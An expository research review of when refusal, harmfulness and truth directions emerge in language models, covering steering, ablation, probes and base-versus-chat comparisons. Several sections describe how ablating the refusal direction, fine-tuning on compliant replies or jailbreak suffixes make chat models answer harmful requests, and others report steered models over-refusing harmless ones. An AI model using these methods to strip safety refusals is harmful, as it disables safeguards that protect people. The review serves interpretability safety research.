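# When refusal, harmfulness and truth directions form during language model training

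## Directions, checkpoints and why timing matters

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. To do this, it computes long vectors of numbers, and many properties of the text correspond to directions in the space of those vectors. This report covers three such directions: a harmfulness direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, a refusal direction that controls whether the model declines a request, and a truth direction that separates true statements from false ones. Most of what researchers know about these directions comes from finished models, and they have more recently started asking when the directions form. The directions might appear in the first few billion tokens of training, grow gradually throughout, or appear only once a developer turns the model into an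 assistant.

### Activations and directions

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers. A token enters as a vector that depends only on the token itself. Each layer adds to that vector using attention, which draws on earlier tokens, and an MLP, a small network that runs at each position. The running total for one token at one layer is called an activation, and it usually has thousands of coordinates.

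A direction is a vector in the same space along which two classes of input differ. It is usually found by difference in means, which subtracts the average activation for one class from the average for the other. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, did this in 13 chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Using 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, they computed a candidate direction for every layer at each of the tokens that follow the instruction, when the model has processed the whole request and is about to reply. They then tested the candidates on another 32 prompts of each kind and kept the one that best suppressed refusal when removed and best induced it when added, provided it had little other effect on the model. They therefore grouped the prompts by harmfulness but chose the direction by its effect on refusal.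 Chat models refuse most harmful requests, so harmfulness and refusal usually occur together, but they are different properties and later work separates them.

Two coordinates are enough to show the arithmetic. The activations in this table are made up.

| Prompt | Class | Activation | Score along (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forge a passport | harmful | (5, 6) | 7.8 |
| Write a phishing email | harmful | (7, 7) | 9.8 |
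| Pick a neighbour's lock | harmful | (3, 5) | 5.8 |
| Kill the weeds in a lawn | harmless | (4, 5) | 6.4 |
| Renew a passport | harmless | (2, 0) | 1.2 |
| Bake bread | harmless | (0, 1) | 0.8 |

The harmful activations average (5, 6) and the harmless ones (2, 2), so the difference in means is (3, 4). Dividing by its length, 5, gives the unit vector (0.6, 0.8). A prompt's score is its position along that vector. The forged passport prompt, for example, scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 6 = 7.8. The scores separate the classes well but not perfectly, since the harmless prompt about killing weeds scores higher than the harmful one about picking a lock.

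AUROC (AUC in some papers) measures this as the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. The table contains nine harmful–harmless pairs, and the harmful prompt scores higher in eight of them, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

A linear probe is a linear classifier that a researcher trains on labelled activations to predict a property of the input. It also yields a direction, but training optimizes that direction for classification, so it need not be the difference in means. Here, training could produce the direction (−1, 2), which is about 63 degrees away from (3, 4). It separates the prompts perfectly, since all three harmful prompts score 7 and no harmless prompt scores above 6. With only six points, that may well be luck, so researchers test probes on examples left out of training.

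Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations to see whether behaviour changes. Adding (3, 4) to the bread prompt's (0, 1) gives (3, 5), which is the lock-picking prompt's position. Ablation means removing a direction or component to test whether a behaviour depends on it. For a unit vector $\hat r$, the operation is $x' = x - \hat r(\hat r^\top x)$. This moves the forged passport prompt from (5, 6) to (0.32, −0.24) and sets all six prompts' scores to zero.

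### From random weights to a chat model

Training starts from random weights. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across a large body of text. After each batch of text, an algorithm updates the weights (one step) to make the correct token more probable. This produces a base model, which continues text but has not been trained to follow instructions or refuse. Post-training turns it into a chat model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example replies, including refusals. Preference training uses pairs of replies and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse; direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common form. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own replies, and training makes those that receive a high reward more probable, for example those with a correct maths answer.

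Real pipelines are more complicated. Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a good example because its developers release so much of it. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter base model was trained on about 6 trillion tokens in pretraining and another 100 billion in a "midtraining" stage, after which the developers extended the length of text it can handle to 65,000 tokens. SFT, DPO and RL follow, but the sequence varies. Fine-tuning of the Instruct version starts from the fine-tuned Think version, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and some experimental variants go directly from the base model to RL. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that the training before SFT already includes instruction data and reasoning traces. This matters for any comparison of base and chat models,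 because a modern "base" model may already have been trained on a good deal of assistant-like text.

Dating a direction requires checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights saved during training. Few developers publish them. The standard choice for pretraining is Pythia, a suite of models from the non-profit group EleutherAI. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the suite as ranging from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, with 154 intermediate checkpoints and a 300-billion-token English corpus. The last checkpoint is step 143,000, so each step covers roughly 2.1 million tokens. Amber, a 7-billion-parameter model from the LLM360 project, also comes with intermediate checkpoints. The OLMo releases cover both pretraining and post-training, which makes them the natural choice for studying refusal,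 although Olmo 3's earliest pretraining checkpoints are not public. Checkpoint files also need to be verified, since Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, compared file hashes and found a corrupted public series for the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model.

Whether a direction counts as early or late depends on what else the model can do by then. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues found that in Pythia, the preference for correct word forms ("I love books" over "I love book") began to rise by about 100 million tokens, around step 50, and levelled off between 1 and 10 billion. The model's internal vectors for words plateaued only after 100 billion tokens. A direction that appeared at step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens, would therefore be late relative to basic grammar but early relative to word meaning.

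### Decodable, causally effective, used

"The model has a truth direction by step 1,000" can mean that a probe can read truth from the activations, that intervening on the direction changes what the model does, or that the model relies on the direction without any intervention. Researchers already distinguish information that a network represents from information that it uses, and *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* (2026) traces this distinction to probing work from 2019, but papers still conflate these claims.

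Decodability is the weakest evidence that a model uses a direction. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use refusal as an example in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. If activations at some layer predict whether the model will refuse, then refusal is decodable from that layer, but the layer does not necessarily compute refusal. An earlier layer may encode some other concept that produces both the activation pattern and the refusal. In a second example, from work by Konrad and colleagues cited in *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a probe could read the moral framing of a text from a pretrained model, but the framing lay almost at right angles to the direction behind the model's moral verdicts and had no measurable effect on them.

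A direction is causally effective if steering along it or ablating it changes behaviour. Arditi and colleagues showed this for the refusal direction: ablating it made chat models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports that the directions that best detect and best control hallucination differ, although people often take results like those for refusal to mean that any direction that detects a behaviour will also control it. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) found a similar gap between detection and control by confining probes to the part of activation space that most influences later layers. Median steering improved by 17% to 118%, depending on the model family, while median classification accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. The unconstrained probes had evidently relied on directions that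 predict well but have little effect on behaviour.

Intervening on a direction can successfully change a model's output even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) shows how this can happen in a toy network. The network multiplies its input by (1, 0, 1) to get a state of three numbers, then outputs the sum of those numbers weighted by (0, 2, 1). An input of 1 therefore gives the state (1, 0, 1) and the output 1. Only the third number carries information from the input to the output. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second would affect the output if it changed, but the network always sets it to zero.

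The direction (1, 1, 0) involves only the two idle numbers. For input 1, ablating it changes the state to (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output drops from 1 to 0. For input 0, the state is all zeros, and copying in the component along (1, 1, 0) from input 1 changes it to (0.5, 0.5, 0), which gives an output of 1. Both tests make the direction look like the whole mechanism, but the network never uses it, and the interventions change the output by activating a dormant pathway. Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in the MLP layers of a trained language model, where the part of their direction that best distinguished two kinds of sentence had no effect downstream.

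*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, treats steering as evidence of causal influence but not, on its own, as an explanation of the mechanism, which seems right. To show that a model uses a direction, researchers also need evidence that the variation along it on ordinary inputs changes the output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found that the internal features that aligned best with a truth probe's weights were not necessarily the ones behind the model's behaviour. They were much better at finding the features behind the behaviour once they also considered how features activate in practice. A readable truth direction also doesn't guarantee true output, because a model's predictions sometimes disagree with the truth it encodes, as Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) note in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language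 Models*.

These properties can appear at different times in training. The most direct test so far is Xun's, which covered six Pythia sizes at eight checkpoints each. The tasks did not involve refusal or truth; one, for example, tested whether the model could give the right answer despite distracting cues. At step 1,000, a probe could read the target variable almost perfectly in every size (AUROC of at least 0.990). The model's output took much longer to reflect it. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the AUROC of the answer score rose from 0.524 to 0.909, passing 0.9 only at the last checkpoint. Steering along the probe's direction had no detectable effect, compared with random pushes of the same size, in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. It made four early combinations worse and one better.

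Xun concludes that representations become readable before they become causal. The evidence on when they become readable looks solid for these tasks, but the evidence on when they become causal is weaker. Xun steered only one layer, using a probe's direction. Such directions steer poorly even in fully trained models, and a difference-in-means direction might have had an effect earlier in training. Both of the study's pre-registered hypotheses about onset also had indeterminate results. Refusal seems to behave differently. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that OLMo has a working refusal direction by the SFT checkpoint and a negligible one in the base model.

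### Why the timing matters

Much of the interest in when these directions form comes from a dispute over whether a model's alignment, its tendency to do what people want, keeps up with its capabilities. *A central AI alignment problem* (Soares, 2022) argues that by default it will not. Soares reasons that many different tasks teach the same lessons about accurate thinking, so training pushes a system towards general competence, but nothing comparable pushes its goals towards human ones. He compares this to evolution, which selected humans for reproduction but produced humans who invented condoms. He expects that at some point a system will start to work well far outside its training conditions (the "sharp left turn"), and that alignment which looked solid in training will then fail. *Some reasons alignment doesn’t generalise well* (2026), an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire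 AI, adds that if a model calculates logarithms badly, its code will fail and expose the error, but nothing similar corrects a model that has learned to flatter. Someone who accepts these arguments has reason to worry about a safety-relevant direction that appears only at the end of training, when the capabilities are already in place.

Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, argues the reverse, because judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about. Reward models, which score a language model's replies during RL, can be small additions to the main network and still work well, and young children know what they want long before they can get it. People also write about their values all the time, so a model should learn them from ordinary text with little extra training. Newer evidence from OpenAI gives this view some support. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues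 (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, devoted 5% of a model's RL data to rewarding traits such as truthfulness and caution. The model beat a baseline with equal compute on 44 of 53 alignment tests outside its training data, with 30 significant gains and three significant losses. OpenAI was testing its own models, but such broad transfer is what we would expect if Millidge is right. In that case, directions for harm and truth should grow along with capability during pretraining, and post-training mostly has to connect them to behaviour.

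Knowing when these directions form will not settle the dispute. An early harmfulness direction shows that the model can tell harmful from harmless, but it doesn't show that this distinction will govern what the model does. Soares said in advance that good answers to moral questions, which are much the same kind of evidence, would not reassure him. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of both camps, identifies the crux as whether a motive to be obedient or harmless survives once an AI's own discoveries keep changing its options, and how closely people supervise it meanwhile. Researchers can use checkpoints to test the narrower claim that the representations alignment would need develop along with capability, instead of having to be added afterwards.

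## Harmfulness and refusal as separate directions in chat models

Because chat models refuse most harmful requests, a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests could track harmfulness, refusal or a mixture of both. Directions for the two properties may form at different points in training, so we need to know which property a direction tracks before asking when it forms.

### A single direction controls refusal

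The single-direction account of refusal comes from Arditi and colleagues, who could suppress or induce refusal with one direction in each of their chat models. The models came from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3) with different methods of safety training. Before the researchers ablated these directions, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test requests.

Later work mostly supports this. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports a weaker ablation result, in which refusals of harmful requests fell from 68% to 20% and the model still answered every harmless one. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) tried up to five directions at once in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. One was enough to induce and suppress safety refusals, and adding more brought little improvement. However, several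 different directions worked about equally well, so the refusal direction isn't unique even though one is enough.

We also can't tell what the direction represents just from its effect on refusal. When Arditi and colleagues added it to a Gemma model and asked about the benefits of yoga, the model declined, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". The direction may have made the model treat yoga as harmful, which led it to refuse as usual, or it may have triggered the refusal directly, and the model then gave its usual justification.

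### Harm at one token, refusal at another

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish between these explanations in three chat models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B). A chat template wraps each request in markers, including a few tokens after the request that signal the assistant's turn. Zhao and colleagues compared the last token of the request with the last token of the template. Both positions have access to the whole request through attention, but the template tokens after the request affect refusal. Removing these tokens reduced refusal of harmful requests from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2, from 96% to 58.9% in Llama 3 and from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2.

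To find out what each position encodes, they looked at requests where harm and refusal come apart. Chat models answer some harmful requests and refuse some harmless ones. Llama 3, for example, refused to explain how to "strangle options to maximise my money". At each layer, Zhao and colleagues averaged the activations for refused harmful requests to get one centre, and those for answered harmless requests to get another. They then scored a new activation $h$ by which centre it resembled more:

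$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{answered harmless}})$$

Here cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. A positive score means the request is closer to the harmful requests that the model refused.

At the last token of the request, the mismatched cases mostly grouped by harmfulness. Harmful requests that the model answered were closer to the centre of the refused harmful requests, and harmless requests that it refused were closer to the centre of the answered harmless ones. At the end of the template, requests grouped instead by whether the model refused them, though in Llama 2 this happened only in the later layers. Zhao and colleagues also checked neighbouring tokens, but both kinds of mismatched case grouped by harmfulness in all three models only at the last token of the request.

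This is good but not conclusive evidence that the two positions encode different things. With the template in place, the models refused almost all of the most blatant requests, so the answered harmful requests measured at the template's end had to come largely from Sorry-Bench, a broader dataset that includes categories models often answer. Part of the reversal could therefore come from milder requests. The separation also varies by model. Averaged over layers, the score at the request's last token correctly classified 93.9% of the harmful requests that Llama 2 answered in normal use, but only 59.3% for Llama 3 and 54.6% for Qwen2. The claim that models recognise harm and answer anyway is therefore much better supported for Llama 2 than for the two newer models.

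Zhao and colleagues then took the difference in means between harmful and harmless requests at each position. They called the difference at the request's last token the harmfulness direction and the one at the template's last token the refusal direction. The two had an average cosine of about 0.1 in Llama 2. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, reports a similar value of 0.16 for the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports at most 0.10 in a multilingual model, where the harm signal peaks in the middle layers and the change that accompanies refusal grows into the late layers. *HARC* (2026) found that the cosine varies with depth and that the directions diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B.

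### Changing the judgement or only the answer

Low cosine similarity alone doesn't show that the harmfulness and refusal directions have different functions, and adding either one can have a similar effect. In Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction made the model refuse up to 94% of harmless requests, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100%. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in Llama 2 and Qwen2. To distinguish the two directions, Zhao and colleagues needed a task in which more harmfulness should produce less refusal-like output.

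A question after each request asked whether the request could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. If the model began to classify a harmless request as harmful, its answer should change from "No" to "Certainly". The table shows the usual outcome in Qwen2. Results were similar with other models and wordings.

| Request | Answer without steering | Steering | Usual answer with steering |
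|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | towards harmfulness | Certainly |
| Harmless | No | towards refusal | No |
| Harmless | No | away from refusal | Certainly |
| Harmful | Certainly | away from harmfulness | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | away from refusal | Certainly |

The harmfulness direction flipped the verdict both ways, as we'd expect if it represents the model's judgement of harm. Adding the refusal direction pushed the answer towards "No", and subtracting it pushed the answer towards "Certainly", whatever the request. The refusal direction seems to affect the answer without changing the model's judgement of harm.

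The evidence about the harmfulness direction is stronger than that about the refusal direction. Answering "No" to a question is not the same as declining to answer it, so the refusal direction may partly encode negative replies in general. The two interventions also differed. Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but added the refusal direction to the whole input because it had almost no effect when they added it only to the request.

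Replication has been mixed. Reblitz-Richardson found that steering along a harm direction flipped 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. But in a stricter test that compared the harm direction with random directions of the same size, it flipped no replies in Llama. The causal evidence for a separate harmfulness direction is therefore reasonably good in Qwen models but weaker in Llama.

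### Compliance training leaves the harm signal in place

Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant replies. The models began to accept harmful requests they hadn't seen in training, but the harm score at the last token of the request barely changed, even as the number of examples grew. A model can evidently stop refusing without losing its representation of harm.

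An appendix to the same paper shows that fine-tuning did not erase the refusal direction. Zhao and colleagues computed a direction by contrasting activations at the end of the template for harmless requests and for harmful requests that the fine-tuned model now answered. Adding this direction to harmless requests still produced high refusal rates, although the effect shrank slightly with more fine-tuning. So both the refusal and harmfulness directions survived, and the training seems to have weakened the link by which a harmful request activates refusal. The refusal direction could still cause refusals when researchers added it, even though the model no longer used it in response to these harmful requests.

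Jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into answering harmful requests, can also affect the refusal and harm scores differently. Nonsense suffixes and role-play templates generally lowered the refusal score, but in some cases the harm score stayed high. Persuasive rewrites sometimes made the harm score negative as well, so those attacks apparently changed how the model classified the request.

### Eleven kinds of refusal and one control

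Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to harm, for example because they lack a capability or the request is too vague to answer. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared eleven categories, including hate speech, help with crime, unqualified professional advice, incomplete questions, questions that treat the model as a person, and harmless requests that sound dangerous. They used three chat models (Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B) and computed a difference in means for each category from 32 prompts that call for refusal and 32 benign ones.

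In Gemma, the eleven directions typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another, and several pairs were nearly perpendicular. If refusal were a single direction, all of these cosines would be near 1. The directions formed two clusters, one for safety and content policy and the other for missing capabilities and unclear requests.

However, steering with any of the directions raised refusal rates on harmful and benign prompts together. Joad and colleagues used a test set of 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each. With the crime direction, Gemma refused every prompt in both groups. With the direction for unsupported requests, it refused 99% of the harmful prompts and 96% of the benign ones. The directions differed mainly in how the model refused, for example by citing a policy or by asking for missing information. Joad and colleagues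 call this a shared one-dimensional control knob.

Part of the similarity is probably a ceiling effect, since directions have little room to differ once a model refuses nearly everything. At lower strengths the non-safety directions took effect more gradually, and in Llama one of them reached refusal rates of only 65% on harmful prompts and 70% on benign ones. Ablation also showed differences that steering did not. Ablating the safety direction in Gemma almost eliminated safety refusals, but the model still refused incomplete, ambiguous, unsupported and humanising requests roughly 30 to 50% of the time. Similarly, when Wang and colleagues instructed models to refuse harmless questions, they could not reliably control these refusals even with five directions at once.

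Joad and colleagues explain the shared control with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. For each category, they listed the 1,000 features that fired more often on refused requests than on answered ones. In one middle layer of Gemma, 517 features appeared on all eleven lists. Different refusal directions could then be different mixtures of mostly the same features, with many more specialised features determining the style of refusal. This is plausible, but ten of the eleven categories used the same pool of benign prompts, and subtracting the same baseline would by itself create some overlap.

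Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, isolated the stylistic part. They took questions about Gemma's system prompt, which the model already declined to answer, and added a direction computed from harmful and neutral prompts. Gemma still refused more than 80% of the time, but words about harm and illegality rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. Random directions produced at most 2.16. The exact numbers don't mean much with only ten questions, but the effect is large. It suggests that a direction computed from this standard contrast represents a reason for refusing as well as a tendency to refuse.

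"The refusal direction" is therefore a reasonable name for a means of controlling refusal, but it misleads as a description of how the model represents refusal. Many directions can make a chat model refuse, and they overlap enough to have similar effects under strong steering. But they don't all encode the same thing, and ablating one doesn't remove every kind of refusal. The standard direction may not capture all refusals of apparently harmful requests, since *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* found that, in representation space, harmless requests the model wrongly refused lay among the ones it answered.

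### Harmfulness has parts too

Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary more by category than refusal directions do. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for other categories, while the matching refusal direction averaged 0.89. Subtracting the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence made the model call all harmful requests in that category harmless, but when the direction for political campaigning was subtracted instead, the model called only 32% of them harmless.

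Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, divided harm much more finely and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained linear probes in Llama-3.1-8B for 55 subconcepts, such as employment scams, weapons and racial hate, using ten prompts for each, and the probes had an average test accuracy of 0.90. In all but one layer, a single shared direction accounted for at least 95% of the probes' total squared length. That would be impossible if the probes differed as much as Zhao and colleagues' category directions. For 55 directions of equal length with a cosine of 0.6 between every pair, the best single direction would account for only about 61%.

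The probes' training data may explain much of the disagreement. All 55 probes used ordinary instructions from one dataset as their safe examples, so any general difference between the harmful examples and that dataset, including phrasing, would push every probe the same way. The probes seem to have learned some of these differences. Those for weapons and data theft both gave high scores to "Halifax" and "spokesman", and accuracy fell to 0.65 on prompts from other datasets. Shah and colleagues also removed each probe's direction and trained a new probe on what remained. The new probes were also highly accurate, so one direction per subconcept didn't capture all the information about harm.

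Ablating all 55 directions barely changed how often the model responded safely to harmful requests (91%, compared with 89% before). If refusal depended on those directions alone, removing them should have made the model less safe. Steering along the shared direction did cut the success rate of one automated jailbreak from 94% to 50%. As with refusal, a single direction can be useful for controlling the model even if it doesn't contain everything the model represents about the concept.

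### What a harmful–harmless contrast can date

Researchers don't use the names "harmfulness direction" and "refusal direction" consistently. Two papers compute the same difference in means between harmful and harmless prompts as Arditi and colleagues. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) calls the result a harmfulness direction, while *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) calls it the refusal direction. Both names may be partly right in a chat model, because the two groups of prompts differ in harmfulness and in how the model responds.

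In a model that doesn't refuse, the contrast between harmful and harmless prompts captures only the difference in harm and accidental differences in topic and wording. It will still produce a direction, and a probe may separate the two classes very well, but neither result is evidence of a refusal direction. The choice of token doesn't solve this problem. The end of the chat template is informative in a chat model because post-training trained the model to prepare its reply there, but a base model may never have seen the template.

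Reblitz-Richardson applied the same contrast to the base and chat versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. Over 13 checkpoints late in pretraining, the cosine between the base model's direction and its final version rose from 0.93 to 1.0, while the cosine between the base model's direction and the chat model's refusal direction stayed between 0.139 and 0.155. The second cosine is above chance, since 95% of comparable random directions fell below 0.070, but it is about as low as the cosine between harmfulness and refusal *within* a chat model. Reblitz-Richardson describes the base direction as a weak precursor of refusal, but it could equally be a harmfulness direction that would never become the refusal direction, however long pretraining continued.

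To find out when a refusal direction forms, researchers need checkpoints that refuse some requests, so that they can compare refused requests with answered ones that are equally harmful. If they can't make that comparison, they can steer each checkpoint and see whether it starts to refuse. Without either test, a growing separation between harmful and harmless requests during pretraining is best read as showing when the harmfulness direction forms.

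## Comparing base models with their chat versions

Researchers can find out what post-training adds by comparing a chat model with its base model. Post-training adjusts the base model's weights, so the coordinates of an activation mean roughly the same thing in both models, and researchers can try a vector from one in the other. This would not work with two models that started from different random weights, because their coordinates would be unrelated.

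Forward transfer means applying a direction found in the base model to the chat model, and backward transfer is the reverse. Researchers can test either one by checking whether the direction still separates two classes of input or whether adding and ablating it still changes behaviour.

Comparisons of base models with their chat versions have led to conclusions that seem to conflict. Arditi and colleagues concluded that the refusal direction already exists in base models and that safety training makes use of it. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) concluded that post-training changes the refusal direction but not the truth direction.

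### The chat model's refusal direction in base models

In an experiment reported in an appendix, Arditi and colleagues ran 128 harmful and harmless instructions through four chat models and their corresponding base models. They added a newline after each instruction and recorded the activation at that newline in every layer. For the chat models only, they also included the part of the chat template that comes before a request. They then computed the cosine similarity between the refusal direction they had already found in each chat model and the activations from that model and its base model.

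The base models' results were much like the chat models'. Activations had a high cosine similarity to the refusal direction on harmful prompts and a low one on harmless prompts.

This shows that the chat model's refusal direction separates harmful from harmless prompts in the base model. It doesn't show that the direction is involved in refusal there, since the appendix reports no steering or ablation of base models. The direction came from a contrast between harmful and harmless prompts, and the test used the same contrast, so the base model would show this separation if the direction included some component of harmfulness. The choice of token makes this more likely, because a newline straight after the request is close to the position where Zhao and colleagues found that activations group by harmfulness and not by refusal. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their directions could represent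 "harm" or "danger".

The result is also compatible with the low cosine (about 0.15) that Reblitz-Richardson found between the base model's harmful–harmless direction and the chat model's refusal direction in Olmo 3. A direction can separate two classes well even if it has a low cosine with the direction from one class to the other, as long as activations don't vary much along it for other reasons.

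### Base models that refuse

*Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) found that base models refuse some harmful requests, contrary to what Arditi and colleagues had assumed. The team, which shared one member with Arditi's, gave 100 harmful instructions to three base models: Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. A reply counted as a refusal if it started with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "As an AI". On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones. Their chat versions refused 90% and 3%.

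A base model only continues text, so it needs a prompt that looks like a conversation before it can refuse anything. Qwen's base model worked with the ordinary chat template. Gemma's repeated the instruction or produced nonsense until the researchers altered the template slightly. For LLaMA's, they used plain labels for the user and the assistant, and removed the chat version's usual opening description of a helpful and polite assistant because this might have prompted the base model to act like one.

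The exact rates depend heavily on the prompt, as Kissane and colleagues acknowledge. When a reader asked whether the three models were pure base models, one author replied with a test of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia, which turned out to be an extreme case. It refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt used plain labels and 100% when the prompt described a polite assistant, although many of the refusals with the second prompt were claims of not understanding or not being able to help. Du and colleagues measured a refusal rate of 21% in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. So base models can refuse, but a single refusal rate is a poor measure of how strong the tendency is.

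Kissane and colleagues next tested whether base and chat models refuse by the same means. They computed a refusal direction for each model as a difference in means over 32 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions. They then intervened on the base models with either the base model's own direction or the chat model's. Adding a direction raised the base models' refusal rate on harmful requests to more than 88% and also made them refuse harmless ones. In Qwen and Gemma, ablating the refusal direction removed nearly all of the base model's refusals.

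Adding the chat model's refusal direction to the base model could cause refusals, and removing it stopped refusals that the base model would otherwise have produced. These results are much better evidence than a cosine similarity. The removal result matters more, because adding a vector might activate a pathway that the base model never uses on ordinary input. Kissane and colleagues conclude that in these two models, post-training strengthens a refusal mechanism that pretraining had already produced.

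### Were these refusals copied from ChatGPT?

Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 both came out after ChatGPT, whose replies soon spread across the web. Their pretraining data may therefore have contained many chatbot refusals, and a model that learned to predict such text would learn to refuse. LLaMA 1 was the control because all its web data predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Its other sources, such as books and code, make up a small share of the data and probably contain few such refusals.

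LLaMA 1 still refused about half of the harmful requests, so base models can evidently learn to refuse without ChatGPT transcripts. Its refusals were often short and blunt, while those of its chat version, Vicuna, came with long moral explanations. Adding a direction still induced refusals, but the base model's own direction often produced what Kissane and colleagues call "incompetent refusals", in which the model says it doesn't understand the request or can't carry it out. A score based on opening phrases doesn't distinguish these from refusals on moral grounds, although Joad and colleagues found that the two kinds have different directions in chat models.

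Ablation showed the clearest difference between the base and chat models. It did not stop the LLaMA base model from refusing harmful requests. Ablating Vicuna's own direction did stop Vicuna from refusing them, but ablating the base model's direction in Vicuna did not. Fine-tuning seems to have given Vicuna a way of refusing that the base model lacked or used very little.

The evidence is too thin to conclude that a single refusal direction forms in pretraining only if the data contain chatbot transcripts. Only one of the three models predates ChatGPT, and it is also less capable than Gemma 2 and sometimes just repeated the instruction. Kissane and colleagues raise both problems, and they acknowledge that nobody outside the companies knows exactly what data Qwen and Gemma were pretrained on. If the data included refusals, by accident or by design, these base models had already received some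 of the training usually associated with post-training.

### The truth direction carries over almost unchanged

Du and colleagues asked the same questions about truth, mainly with three versions of Llama-3.1-8B: the base model, Meta's Instruct model, and an SFT model that other researchers had fine-tuned from the base model on the open Tülu 3 dataset. They used six sets of short statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", about half of them false. In each model, they computed a truth direction as the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements at layer 12. They always computed the direction from five of the sets and tested it on the sixth, so a direction that only reflected something about cities, for example, would do badly.

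The truth directions of the base, SFT and Instruct models had high cosine similarities with one another. To test forward transfer, Du and colleagues used the base model's direction for steering and to classify statements from the other two models' activations. The prompt contained four worked examples, then a statement and the words "This statement is:", which the models normally completed with "TRUE" or "FALSE". Adding the truth direction should change "FALSE" to "TRUE", and subtracting it should do the reverse.

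They scored the steering by how much of the possible change it achieved. Let $P$ be the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) over the false statements before steering, and $\tilde P$ the same average afterwards. The intervention effect is

$$\text{IE} = \frac{\tilde P - P}{1 - P}$$

The largest possible value of $\tilde P$ is 1, so an effect of 1 means the model now labels every false statement true with certainty. An effect of 0 means nothing changed. For example, if steering moved the average from −0.8 to 0.82, the effect would be 1.62/1.8, or 0.9. A corresponding formula measures the change from true to false. The table shows the results for the Instruct model.

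| Statements about | Accuracy, Instruct direction | Accuracy, base direction | Steering effect, Instruct direction | Steering effect, base direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 94.7% | 95.9% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish words | 95.2% | 98.9% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors | 88.7% | 92.2% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Animal classes | 98.8% | 96.5% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Chemical symbols | 96.2% | 95.1% | 0.73 | 0.77 |
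| Scientific facts | 82.5% | 80.9% | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The base model's direction steered the Instruct model about as well as the Instruct model's own. In one example, the Instruct model classified "The city of Paris is in China" as false with certainty, and adding either direction made it answer "TRUE" with probability 0.94. Results for the SFT model and for Mistral-7B were similar. The base direction did slightly better in 16 of the 18 steering comparisons, and the largest difference was 0.04.

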